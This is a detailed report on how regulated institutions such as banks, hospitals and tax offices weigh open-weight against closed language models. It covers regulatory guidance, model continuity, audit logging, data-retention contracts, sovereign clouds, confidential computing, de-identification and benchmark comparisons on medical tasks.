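### Validation: does the model stay the same?

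An institution that tests a model wants the results to stay valid. This is easier with a local model because the developer can't change it without notice.

US bank regulators have long expected banks to validate their models, traditionally statistical tools such as credit scores. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 rules in April and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks normally validate a model before first using it. Experts examine its design and assumptions, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring the model in case conditions change. The guidance recommends the same checks for vendors' products, even though the bank may not receive the code, data or method behind them.

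A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents from the guidance because they are new and changing quickly, so the guidance is a weaker argument for local models than it appears to be. It is also not enforceable. Regulators can't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, repeats the exclusion and announces a planned request for information about banks' use of AI. Advice that federal model-risk guidance requires a frozen language model is therefore out of date.

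The OCC partly filled the gap in November, when its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for the examiners who inspect banks. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence in general. The OCC (2026) suggests grading each use by how much harm a failure could do, how much the system is allowed to do by itself and how closely people oversee it. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. Under this approach, a bank that uses a model to summarize loan files needs fewer controls than one that lets the model approve the loans, whether or not the model is local.

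The framework creates no new duties for banks, as Morrison Foerster stresses in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), but it shows them what examiners may ask about. A local model makes the answers simpler on several points in the law firm's summary. Banks may need to adapt their testing if a model's outputs vary or if a third party continuously updates it, and to reconsider privacy when the model or provider changes. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, are moving in the same direction. Their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

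To protect customers from unannounced changes, many closed developers let them choose a dated version of a model, whose parameters stay the same until the developer retires it. But the software and hardware that run the model can still change. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse, although customers had changed nothing (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025). One fault sent requests to servers with the wrong configuration and in its worst hour affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

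A hospital can cause the same kind of fault by updating the software on its own server, but it knows when it makes the update and can repeat its tests first.

The rules for medical devices are binding and stricter, but they apply to fewer uses. In the United States, a tool that only drafts discharge letters is generally not a medical device. Software that analyses scans usually is, and so is some software that recommends a treatment without letting the doctor check the reasons. The manufacturer must get a new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change, unless the change is covered by a plan that the FDA approved in advance. The plan describes the change, how the manufacturer will test it and what could go wrong. A company that builds a device on a closed model therefore has to make sure that the developer can't change the model outside the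 plan. With an open-weight model, the company can keep the same model file for as long as it sells the device.

European law gives hospitals a more direct reason to build locally. Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses itself from most of the requirements for commercial products. The hospital must have a quality management system, keep the device within its own organization, and explain why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The exemption doesn't explicitly exclude closed models, but open-weight models suit such devices better because a hospital would find it harder to document a component that it can't inspect and that the developer may withdraw.

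### Continuity: what if the supplier disappears?

Developers retire closed models regularly. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 to developers in February 2025, announced in April that it would remove the model from the API, and removed it in July. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. That is enough time for a software company to switch models, but a bank that has to repeat months of testing may struggle. An institution can keep using a downloaded model for as long as it has working hardware, though the model will get no security fixes if its developer has stopped supporting it.

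Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has governed how banks, insurers and other financial firms rely on outside computing services. If a service supports a critical or important function, Article 28 requires the firm to have, and test, a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business. Article 29 requires the firm to consider, before signing a contract, whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already depends on it for other services. Article 30 lists what the contract must contain, including where the supplier processes data and, for critical or important functions, rights of inspection.

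Banks can still use closed models under these rules, but the rules give even a bank that prefers a closed model a reason to keep an open-weight one installed as a fallback. The bank can test both models on the same tasks and switch if the closed service fails. In an emergency, a gap of a few months in general capability would often be tolerable. Open models are further behind on long tasks, so the bank would need to check that the fallback can do them.

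DORA defines an outside service as one that a supplier provides on an ongoing basis, so a downloaded model that nobody outside the bank maintains probably does not count as one. The bank must still manage the risks of its own systems, and a company it pays to run the server would count as a supplier.

Concentration also matters for the financial system. If most banks use models from the same three developers, an outage or a common error could affect them all at once. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people familiar with the matter in reporting that banking regulators are increasing their efforts to contain AI risks. DORA lets European authorities supervise critical suppliers directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.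 OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it, although banks can reach their models through those clouds. Concentration would remain if every bank downloaded the same open-weight model, because they would all share its errors, but they couldn't all lose access to it on the same day.

A supplier can also become unavailable for political reasons. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which shuts its models out of military contracts. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused to accept any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, although a California court had ruled in August that a parallel designation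 under another law was unconstitutional retaliation. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

A hospital without military contracts could keep using Claude, but a defence contractor that had built its Pentagon work around Claude had to replace it because of a dispute the contractor had no part in. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and every developer that runs a closed model for its customers has that ability. A developer loses most of that ability once a customer has downloaded the weights.

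Open weights protect an institution if the supplier stops providing the model, but not if a government bans it. If a regulator prohibited banks from using Chinese models, a bank would have to switch off its local copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro even though it would still work.

### Audit: can anyone reconstruct what happened?

If a taxpayer appeals a decision three years after a tax office used a model to prepare it, the office may have to show which documents the model received, what it wrote, and what the responsible official changed. HIPAA's security rule similarly requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic patient data. A useful log for an AI system would include the user, the time, the prompt, any documents the system added, the exact model version and settings, the answer, and whether anyone approved it.

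*A review for navigating the trade-offs* (Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues, 2026) lists auditability, access to logs and reproducible results among the advantages of open models for extracting information from medical records. The advantage is smaller for logs than for reproducibility. An institution that uses a closed model through an API can save every prompt and answer, but it can't see everything the provider's system did in between, such as which filters ran. It may also be unable to repeat a test three years later, because the developer will probably have retired the model by then. An institution with an open-weight model can archive the model file together with the software that ran it.

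Even then, the same prompt may not produce the same answer. Models usually pick each token partly at random. An institution can switch this off by having the model always pick the most probable one, but the answers can still vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He (2025) of Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers.

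The cause was the way servers process several users' requests together. The size of the group changes the order in which the processor adds numbers, and because computers round each result, a different order gives a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then differs too. He rewrote the relevant calculations so that they no longer depended on the size of the group. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the model ran more slowly. A hospital or tax office that controls its own server can accept slower answers in exchange for consistency when it makes important decisions, whereas a customer of a closed service can do so only if the provider offers the option.

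Reproducing a model's answer doesn't explain it. If the model misread a tax return, an exact rerun will repeat the error, and the official still has to give the court a reason that is valid without relying on the model.

Detailed logs also put confidentiality at risk. They contain the same diagnoses, account details and legal advice as the prompts, often in one place. A local system keeps them away from the provider, but the institution must decide who may read them and when to delete them. The GDPR does not allow the institution to keep personal data longer than necessary, while an auditor may want the complete record years later.

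## Ways to use closed models with sensitive data

An institution can often satisfy the same rules with a closed model, which gives it less reason to accept a weaker open-weight one. Providers now offer to delete prompts immediately, run the model in a particular country, lock their own staff out of the servers, or install the model in the customer's building. An institution can also remove or withhold the sensitive text. Most of these arrangements have drawbacks, and often the institution loses access to the developer's best model.

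### Contracts with no data retention

By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and answers from its API for up to 30 days to look for misuse. Under a zero-retention contract, it discards them once the model has answered. These contracts protected some customers from the court order to preserve ChatGPT conversations.

Zero retention has exceptions. OpenAI must approve each customer, and the contract doesn't cover functions that need storage, such as file uploads, large batches of requests and fine-tuning. OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention for a particular model and customer after written notice. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag it. Anthropic keeps the results of those checks in any case. Legitimate work could trigger a flag, for example at a hospital's poisons unit or a law firm defending a hacker.

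The greater drawback of zero retention is that it limits access to more capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models the company considers capable enough to need extra safeguards, including every version of Claude Fable. Anthropic requires at least 30 days' data retention for these models on every cloud platform, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. A bank with an ordinary zero-retention contract therefore has to use a less capable model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, unless it qualifies for a temporary exemption for internal applications.

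Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the intended replacement for that exemption, which will launch in phases from autumn 2026. The customer stores the logs in cloud storage it controls, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software searches the logs for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends any alerts to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to read the logs. Wells Fargo helped design the system and welcomed having its logs in "a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys". One drawback, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, is that the customer needs staff to handle the alerts.

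Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's choice to keep zero retention for its strongest models with Anthropic's logging requirement. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes its new monitoring system, which also searches content in the customer's own storage. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert. However, the company keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, which it must report by law.

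American hospitals may not need zero retention, because HIPAA lets an AI provider keep patient data if it protects the data properly. Anthropic offers a separate HIPAA arrangement under a business associate agreement, but it excludes file uploads, batch processing and the programming tool Claude Code.

### Regional, sovereign and government clouds

A provider that stores data in a country doesn't necessarily run the model there. OpenAI offers ten storage regions but runs models in only three of them: the United States, Europe and, for some models, the United Arab Emirates. If a British hospital chooses the UK region, OpenAI stores its data in Britain but may process its prompts elsewhere. OpenAI also charges 10% extra for regional service on models released since March 2026.

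Sovereign clouds go further by restricting who operates the servers. Fröhlich and Söldner report in *AWS Sovereign Cloud* that Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026, keeps data in the EU, employs only EU-based operating staff and belongs to a company under German law. That company's parent is American, so the CLOUD Act may still apply. The models Amazon announced for it in May were its own small Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI, so the announcement included no leading closed model.

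Microsoft expanded its sovereign cloud in October with software that can run disconnected from Microsoft, encryption keys that customers hold, and European oversight of operators. Frontier Research's *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (2026) distinguishes this operational control from real independence from the supplier. Buyers may struggle with the distinction, since one in three business leaders surveyed for the Canadian AI developer Cohere had trouble explaining sovereign AI in their own words, according to its *Sovereign AI in Germany*.

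The US government has separate clouds with security authorizations for public agencies and their contractors. New models reach these clouds late, but the delay varies a lot:

- OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure* (2026) announced it for classified work 35 days later.
- Microsoft (2026) offered GPT-5.6 to commercial customers on 9 July and, according to Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026), to users of Azure Government on 9 September.
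- In June 2026, the newest OpenAI model that Microsoft listed for Azure Government was GPT-5.1, then seven months old.

More secret work doesn't necessarily mean a longer wait for new models. Intelligence agencies had GPT-5.2 while the ordinary government cloud still listed GPT-5.1. The ordinary cloud's seven-month delay was long enough to cancel the advantage of a closed model, since Kimi K2.6, available for download since April, scores between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 on the ECI, and GPT-5.1 presumably does too.

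Agencies can sometimes get a model sooner by another route. In August, federal agencies could already use GPT-5.6 through an authorized version of ChatGPT Enterprise (Nextgov/FCW, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, 2026). Amazon's government cloud offered Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 to contractors with export-controlled military data by October (송, *AWS GovCloud서 클로드 코드 쓴다…오푸스·소넷 5.5로 ITAR 업무 길 열려*, 2026).

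### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses special functions of the processor to keep a prompt unreadable to the people who run the server, even while the model processes it:

1. Encrypted memory: the processor sets aside an isolated area for the model's software and encrypts everything that area writes to main memory, using a key that never leaves the chip. An administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. The graphics processor closes its own memory to other programs, and the two chips encrypt the traffic between them.
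2. Attestation: the processor computes a fingerprint of the software in the isolated area, which changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key from the chip's manufacturer. The hospital's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version the hospital approved.
3. Keys: the isolated software creates a pair of encryption keys and puts the public one in the signed message. The hospital's computer encrypts the prompt with it, and only the isolated software has the private key that can decrypt the prompt.

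If a court orders the provider to hand over the prompt, the provider has nothing readable to give. If the court orders it to change the software to record prompts, the software's fingerprint changes and the hospital's computer will not send anything. Germany's national electronic patient record uses a form of this technique to prevent the system's operators from accessing patients' files, although not for running language models.

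The fingerprint shows which software is running, but not whether it is harmless. Attestation will still succeed if the approved version writes prompts to an unprotected log. Someone the hospital trusts has to inspect the code, and the developer of a closed model may not allow that. The length and timing of encrypted messages can also reveal something about their topic.

Physical access is a more serious weakness. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. Because the processor always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, they could use the repetitions to recover secret keys, including keys for attestation. With those keys, an attacker can make an unprotected server look like a protected one. Intel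 and AMD do not count physical attacks among the threats their products defend against. But the company that runs the data centre has physical access, and it is the one the hospital wants to keep out. Confidential computing therefore protects well against curious administrators and remote intruders, but less well against a determined data-centre operator.

The technique usually slows the model only slightly and doesn't make its answers worse. Amazon similarly promises that its staff have no way to see prompts and answers, which it calls Zero Operator Access. An institution should ask whether it can check this by attestation or has to trust Amazon.

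### Closed models in the customer's building

Confidential computing can also protect a developer that installs its model on a customer's site. The developer can keep the weights in an isolated area that only its own software can open, to stop the customer from copying them. *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes a Dell machine with eight NVIDIA processors that runs Gemini with no outside connection and loses the model when someone unplugs the machine.

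Google was the first leading developer to offer its closed models on customers' premises. Anthropic and OpenAI had no equivalent when TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* covered the plan in 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reports that Gemini became generally available for air-gapped sites that August. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* also describes a connected version, in which Google manages hardware inside the customer's network. Enterprise AI World's *Google Cloud Announces Gemini is Available on Google Distributed Cloud* reports that early customers included three Singaporean public bodies, one of them the government's technology agency. An air-gapped site gets a new version of Gemini only when someone brings it in, so its model falls behind Google's newest between updates.

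Buyers should check whether a vendor uses "on-premises" to mean the buyer's premises or its own. The hosting company Cirrascale offers Gemini "on-premises", but the servers are in Cirrascale's own data centres, according to StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* (2026).

Claude followed on 2 December 2026, when Amazon announced in *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) that customers can run it in their own data centres through a service called AWS AI Factories. The customer provides space and power, while Amazon installs and operates the processors, storage and software. Prompts and answers stay in the building, and Amazon says Anthropic has no access to them. OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities*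 (2026).

Competition from open-weight models may be part of the reason. Сизов (2026), in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, suggests the service lets Anthropic reach heavily regulated organizations that would otherwise run an open model on their own hardware. Amazon names the Turkish bank Akbank and the oil company Petrobras as interested, but doesn't claim either is using the service yet. Two days after the announcement, it was too early to know how well the service works. Amazon also hadn't stated a price or said whether British customers could get it, according to KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises*.

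KIberblick's *Claude on-premises* (2026) lists Opus, Sonnet and Haiku as the available models, so customers apparently can't get Fable this way. It also warns that customers still depend on both Amazon and Anthropic. The hardware is in the customer's building, but Amazon controls it, so this is not fully on-premise deployment. A bank could not run the model itself if Amazon ended the service, and an American court could still give Amazon orders about the equipment. A small clinic is also unlikely to buy a service that installs part of a data centre.

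Smaller developers give the customer more control. Cohere offers its models for private deployment on the customer's premises or in an isolated part of a cloud, and has worked with Royal Bank of Canada on a version of its software for banks. Mistral sells licences to run its closed models on customers' own servers. When it launched Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, it said four processors were enough to run the model. Neither company is among the three leading closed developers, so an institution should test their models against the best open-weight ones before paying for a licence. It can also download Mistral Large 4 instead of licensing one of Mistral's closed models.

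### Removing identifiers

A hospital can use a small local model to remove names, dates and addresses from its letters before sending them to a closed model. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* (Nahm, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists de-identification among the suitable tasks for models with seven or eight billion parameters, which run on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The hospital can then use the newest closed model, although that model may do worse if missing dates hide the order of events. Photographs are harder to de-identify because pictures of skin can show features that identify the patient.

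Suppose a hospital de-identifies 10,000 letters, each containing ten identifiers, with a tool that finds 98% of identifiers. The tool misses 2,000. If it misses them independently of each other, the chance that a letter has no identifiers left is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, so about 1,830 letters still contain at least one. If the misses cluster in unusual letters, the number is smaller, but it can't be below 200 because each letter has only ten identifiers.

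HIPAA allows two ways to de-identify data. Under the first, the hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers and most dates more precise than a year. All 1,830 letters fail this test. If the hospital sends them to a company without a business associate agreement, it has disclosed patient data unlawfully. It must then treat the disclosure as a breach unless a risk assessment shows a low probability that the data was compromised. The hospital must report a breach to the federal government within 60 days if it affects 500 or more patients, and this one probably would.

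The second way is for a qualified expert to determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. An expert could accept some missed identifiers, since a stray date reveals much less than a surname. The University of California, San Francisco obtained outside certification for clinical notes that it de-identifies with its own software, though for research, not for use with a closed model. Replacing identifiers with realistic false ones also helps, because a reader then can't tell which remaining names are real.

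Under the GDPR, the letters would remain personal data for the hospital even if the tool worked perfectly, because the hospital keeps the originals and can match them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that such data is not necessarily personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone. A provider can hardly rely on that ruling if the letters it receives still contain patients' names.

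The hospital should therefore sign the same contract it would need for unedited letters. The 2,000 missed identifiers are then not a violation in themselves, and the 98,000 that the tool removed can't leak from the provider's servers. The hospital would still need the contract with a better tool. A tool that found 99.9% of the identifiers would miss 100, and it would have to find more than 99.999% to miss fewer than one on average.

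### Sending only some tasks out

An institution can also use two models, a local one for sensitive work and a closed one for the rest. A bank's programmers could use Claude Fable 5.2 on code that contains no customer data, while its credit officers use an open-weight model on the bank's own server. The bank then gives up capability only on the sensitive work. Radiologists in Bonn did something similar when they tested GPT-5 and Gemini on invented examination requests.

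Software can route each request by checking it for sensitive content, but it will make mistakes. If a tax office makes 300 requests a day that contain taxpayers' data and the software recognizes 98% of them, six will go to the closed model every day. Routing by application is safer because nothing from the tax records system can reach the closed model. Some harmless text will go to the weaker model as a result, but that is a much smaller problem.

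Sending the hard tasks to a closed model works less well, because the hardest cases in a hospital tend to be about real patients. A doctor can sometimes turn a case into a general question, such as how two drugs interact in someone with kidney failure. If a local model does this automatically, it may leave in an identifying detail, as a de-identification tool can.

A customer can also separate its work within a single provider. Anthropic lets a customer with zero data retention turn on 30-day retention for one workspace, which can then use Fable while the others keep zero retention.

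### Renting an open-weight model

An institution that is allowed to send its data to a cloud company can rent an open-weight model there instead of a closed one, under similar contracts and in the same regions. The model's developer doesn't operate it, so the developer can't impose a monitoring rule like Anthropic's, and only the cloud company's terms matter. If those terms or the law change, the institution can move the same model to another cloud company or to its own server. It should repeat its main tests after the move, because the new host may use a different quantization.

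| Option | What stays inside | Who could still read the text | Cost in capability or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-retention contract | Nothing, but the provider keeps no routine copy | The provider while the model runs, or later if it flags the text | No Claude Fable without an exemption or the new safeguards |
| Regional or sovereign cloud | Nothing, but the data may stay in the region | The provider, and possibly a foreign court | Fewer models, or a surcharge |
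| US government cloud | Nothing | The cloud's authorized operators | About one to seven months in the cases above |
| Confidential computing | Control over who can decrypt the prompt | An attacker with physical access, or anyone if the software is faulty | Slightly slower answers, and few closed models |
| Closed model on site | Prompts and answers | The operator, if the isolation fails | Apparently no Fable, and updates may come late |
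| Removing identifiers | Most identifiers | The provider, including any missed identifiers | Lost detail, but any model |
| Sending only some tasks out | Sensitive tasks | The provider, for tasks sent out by mistake | A weaker model for sensitive tasks |
| Rented open-weight model | Nothing | The cloud company | About three months behind with the best model |

Institutions still need a fallback under any of the arrangements for closed models, because a developer or a government can withdraw the model. In June 2026, Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic after the United States restricted access to AI (Abdullahi, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*, 2026).

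## How open and closed models compare on regulated work

The best open models match closed ones on some regulated tasks and are far behind on others. A hospital therefore can't infer from a lag of a few months on a general index whether a local model can sort its radiology reports. For a few narrow tasks, a specialized model too small to work as a chatbot does better than either.

### Extracting and rewriting text

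Radiologists write their reports as free text, but databases and alert systems need separate fields. The University of Bonn's *From text to structured information securely with AI* (2025) compares how well 17 open and four closed models extract these fields from thousands of reports, some public and in English, others confidential and in German. On the public reports, the closed models had no advantage over some of the open ones, though that result may not carry over to German.

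A harder part of the same work is telling whether a report confirms a finding or rules it out. An alert for "dissection", a tear in the wall of an artery, should ignore the phrase "no evidence of dissection". In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave three large models ten worked examples each and measured their F1 scores on 1,200 English-language reports from a Taiwanese hospital group. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of what it should and flags little else. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat scored 0.974, the open-weight Gemma 4 31B scored 0.957, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.950.

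These scores imply about five errors for every 100 correct detections with GPT-5.3 Chat, and about nine with Gemma 4. The true difference may be smaller, because the researchers refined the prompt using GPT-5.3 Chat. A hospital could reasonably accept Gemma's errors in a tool that only highlights words for a radiologist who reads the whole report anyway.

Bahaaeldin and colleagues, the radiologists in Bonn, gave five models 100 requests for scans. The models first had to rewrite each request more clearly. Their radiologist judged the new text an improvement in at least 92% of cases for every model, open or closed. The models also had to choose the type of scan, the part of the body, the contrast phase (when to take images relative to the injection of a dye) and the urgency. Here GPT-5 did much better than OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which the team ran on its own server:

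| Choice | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| CT or MRI | 100% | 95% |
| Part of the body | 100% | 97% |
| Contrast phase | 95% | 86% |
| Urgency | 80% | 51% |
| All four correct | 76% | 40% |

Small differences in accuracy compound when all four choices have to be right. If mistakes in the four choices are independent, gpt-oss-120b should get 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.86 × 0.51, or 40%, of requests completely right, which matches its actual result. Most of its deficit comes from urgency, which it got right 51% of the time. If it had matched GPT-5's 80% on urgency, it would have gotten 63% of requests completely right.

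Urgency depends partly on a hospital's customs, which no model could infer from the request. The graders also counted every mismatch in urgency as an error, but accepted reasonable alternatives for the other choices. A hospital could therefore let staff set the urgency and use a local model for the other choices.

GPT-5's lead over gpt-oss-120b also shrank when the models had to answer in a fixed format, which a hospital would need in order to pass the answers to its scheduling software. GPT-5 fell from 76% to 53%, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 53% to 66%, and gpt-oss-120b stayed almost the same at 41%. With only 100 requests, the difference between 53% and 41% could be chance. A hospital that compared the models in a chat window would have picked GPT-5, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher in the format its software needs.

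For comparison, a third-year trainee radiologist got 80% of requests completely right. A first-year trainee got 19% alone and 65% with GPT-5's help. The researchers didn't test whether an open model would have helped as much.

### Diagnosis and treatment

Healthcare Innovation's *Open-Source AI Tools Show Promise in Comparative Study* (2025) describes the first study in which an open model matched a well-known closed model on hard diagnoses. Harvard researchers used 92 puzzling cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found Llama 3.1 405B on par with GPT-4. Llama's suggestions included the correct diagnosis 70% of the time and GPT-4's 64%, which is no real difference with so few cases. GPT-4 was already two years old when the study came out.

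Munim and colleagues compared more recent models on 207 radiology cases published in 2025. The models read the patient's history and a written description of the images, then picked a diagnosis from a list. GPT-5 got 88.9% right and gpt-oss-120b 84.1%. On 130 questions about eye diseases, DeepSeek-R1 got 79.2%, gpt-oss-120b 77.7% and GPT-5 73.8%. All these scores are uncertain by several percentage points, so the study supports rough parity more than a ranking. Choosing from a list is also easier than coming up with the diagnosis, and a radiologist had already interpreted the images.

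The same researchers tested whether models could grade medical advice as experts do. They used 125 patient cases from an earlier study in which clinicians had scored models' suggested diagnoses and treatments from 1 to 5. DeepSeek's models had done about as well as GPT-4o in that study. On diagnoses, gpt-oss-120b's median score matched the experts', while GPT-5 graded too strictly. GPT-5 matched the experts on treatments. A hospital might use a local model this way to check a sample of another model's answers without sending them outside the hospital.

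Treatment decisions are much harder for every model. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 2,005 decisions in cancer care, 1,586 from American treatment guidelines and 419 from published reports of colorectal cancer cases. A fixed program rather than another AI model scored the answers, and two oncologists who checked a sample agreed with it in 93% of their judgments.

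| Model | Access | Guideline decisions correct | Colorectal cases correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 37.2% | 28.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | open-weight | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 30.2% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open-weight | 27.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | closed | 15.8% | 19.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 led on the guidelines by a statistically clear margin and cost 5.5 times as much to run as GLM-5.1. The researchers ran every model through an outside service, so this ratio compares online prices and doesn't show what GLM-5.1 would cost on a hospital's own server. Three models ranked between GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and the differences among these five were too small to be reliable. Zhang and colleagues count four of the five as open-weight, including Qwen3.6-Plus, which Weng and colleagues do not describe as open-weight.

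GLM-5.1's lead on the colorectal cases is less meaningful than it looks, because answers were scored against what the patient's doctors had actually done. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, so a model could lose points for recommending the standard treatment.

Open models also have a weakness that the averages don't show. Some guideline questions required the model to notice that a different part of the guideline applied to the patient, for example because a breast cancer had spread to the brain. GPT-5.5 got 14.0% of these right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 13.2%, while no open model got more than 2.2%. Zhang and colleagues argue that the models lack judgment about which rules apply more than they lack medical knowledge.

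On about 21% of guideline questions, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended going ahead when they should have asked for more information or checked whether the patient was eligible. The other seven models, including all the open ones, did this on 4 to 8%. This favors the open models, but the test rewards caution, because 84% of its guideline questions called for more information before acting.

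For 42% of the questions, none of the nine models gave the correct answer. A hospital using the best of them, open or closed, would still need an oncologist to make every decision.

### Small general models on French hospital records

Many hospitals can't run GLM-5.1 or even gpt-oss-120b. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* tested six open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on French-language records from a hospital in Lausanne. The results show what small models can do, but not how far they trail GPT or Claude, because the study included no closed model.

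In the easiest task, the researchers inserted two sentences into different parts of a discharge letter, one giving a dinosaur's name as Jackson and the other stating that Jackson was purple. They then asked for the dinosaur's color. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 0.998. The other tasks went worse:

| Task | Sample | Best result among the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Find a planted fact | 500 letters | F1 of 0.998 |
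| Find immune-related side effects | 400 letters | F1 of 0.35 |
| Find personal identifiers | 3,687 records | F1 of 0.34 |
| Translate letters into English | 20 letters | Doctors satisfied with three models |
| Rewrite letters for patients | 14 letters | Doctors dissatisfied with readability |
| Suggest diagnoses and treatments | 10 cases | Doctors satisfied with none |

The result for personal identifiers matters most to a hospital that wants to remove them from its letters before sending the letters to a closed model. In Lausanne, five of the six small models scored zero at finding names, although Nahm and colleagues consider small models suitable for this job. One of the five gave the name "John Doe" for every record, perhaps because its developers had trained it to avoid revealing personal data.

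The Lausanne models had no worked examples or documents to consult. They were fairly old, and the newest Mistral model among them dated from January 2025. A current model of similar size with ten examples in its prompt would probably do better, but the hospital would have to test that.

### Why a small specialized model can do better

The hospital in Lausanne already had a model for finding identifiers, and it scored 0.94. It used RoBERTa, a design older than ChatGPT, and such models have at most a few hundred million parameters. The hospital had fine-tuned it on 3,010 of its own documents, in which people had marked every identifier.

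A token-classification model reads a whole passage at once and assigns each token a label, such as "name", "date" or "neither", instead of writing text. It can pick the wrong label, but it can't invent a name or ignore the requested format. Fine-tuning adjusts its parameters for this one decision. A general model has to work out from the prompt which words qualify, find them all, and write them out correctly, and it can fail at each step.

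Labeled examples also teach a model local rules that are hard to put into words. Weng and colleagues wanted their system to treat "acute infarct cannot be excluded" as a possible finding, but to treat an infarct as absent if the report found no sign of one and only suggested an MRI to be sure. Three small models trained on 4,200 labeled reports to make this distinction scored 0.982 to 0.985, slightly better than GPT-5.3 Chat with a long prompt and ten examples. In Bonn, training on more than 3,500 reports removed any relevant difference in performance between the largest open model and one 1,200 times smaller.

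The drawback is the cost of labeling thousands of reports. Weng and colleagues had a large model label them and trained small models on those labels, which is a form of distillation. These small models scored about 0.04 lower than models trained on human labels when there were few reports, and about 0.02 lower when there were many. It made little difference whether GPT-5.3 Chat or Gemma 4 supplied the labels. A hospital could therefore label the reports with Gemma and train the small model on its own server, without sending any reports outside.

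A specialized model only does the task it was trained for. Specialized models may be the cheapest good solution for a hospital with three or four high-volume tasks, but they won't help a doctor who wants to ask a new question about a patient's record.

### What fine-tuning and retrieval add

Fine-tuning can also improve a general model. Munim and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, which fits on a 16 GB graphics card, on 1,895 older cases from the same collection as their radiology test. Its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 86.5%, within 2.4 points of GPT-5. Because the training and test cases shared a source and format, the gain would probably be smaller on a hospital's own reports.

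The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's parameters alone and trains a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's tables of parameters, the adapted model uses

W + B × A

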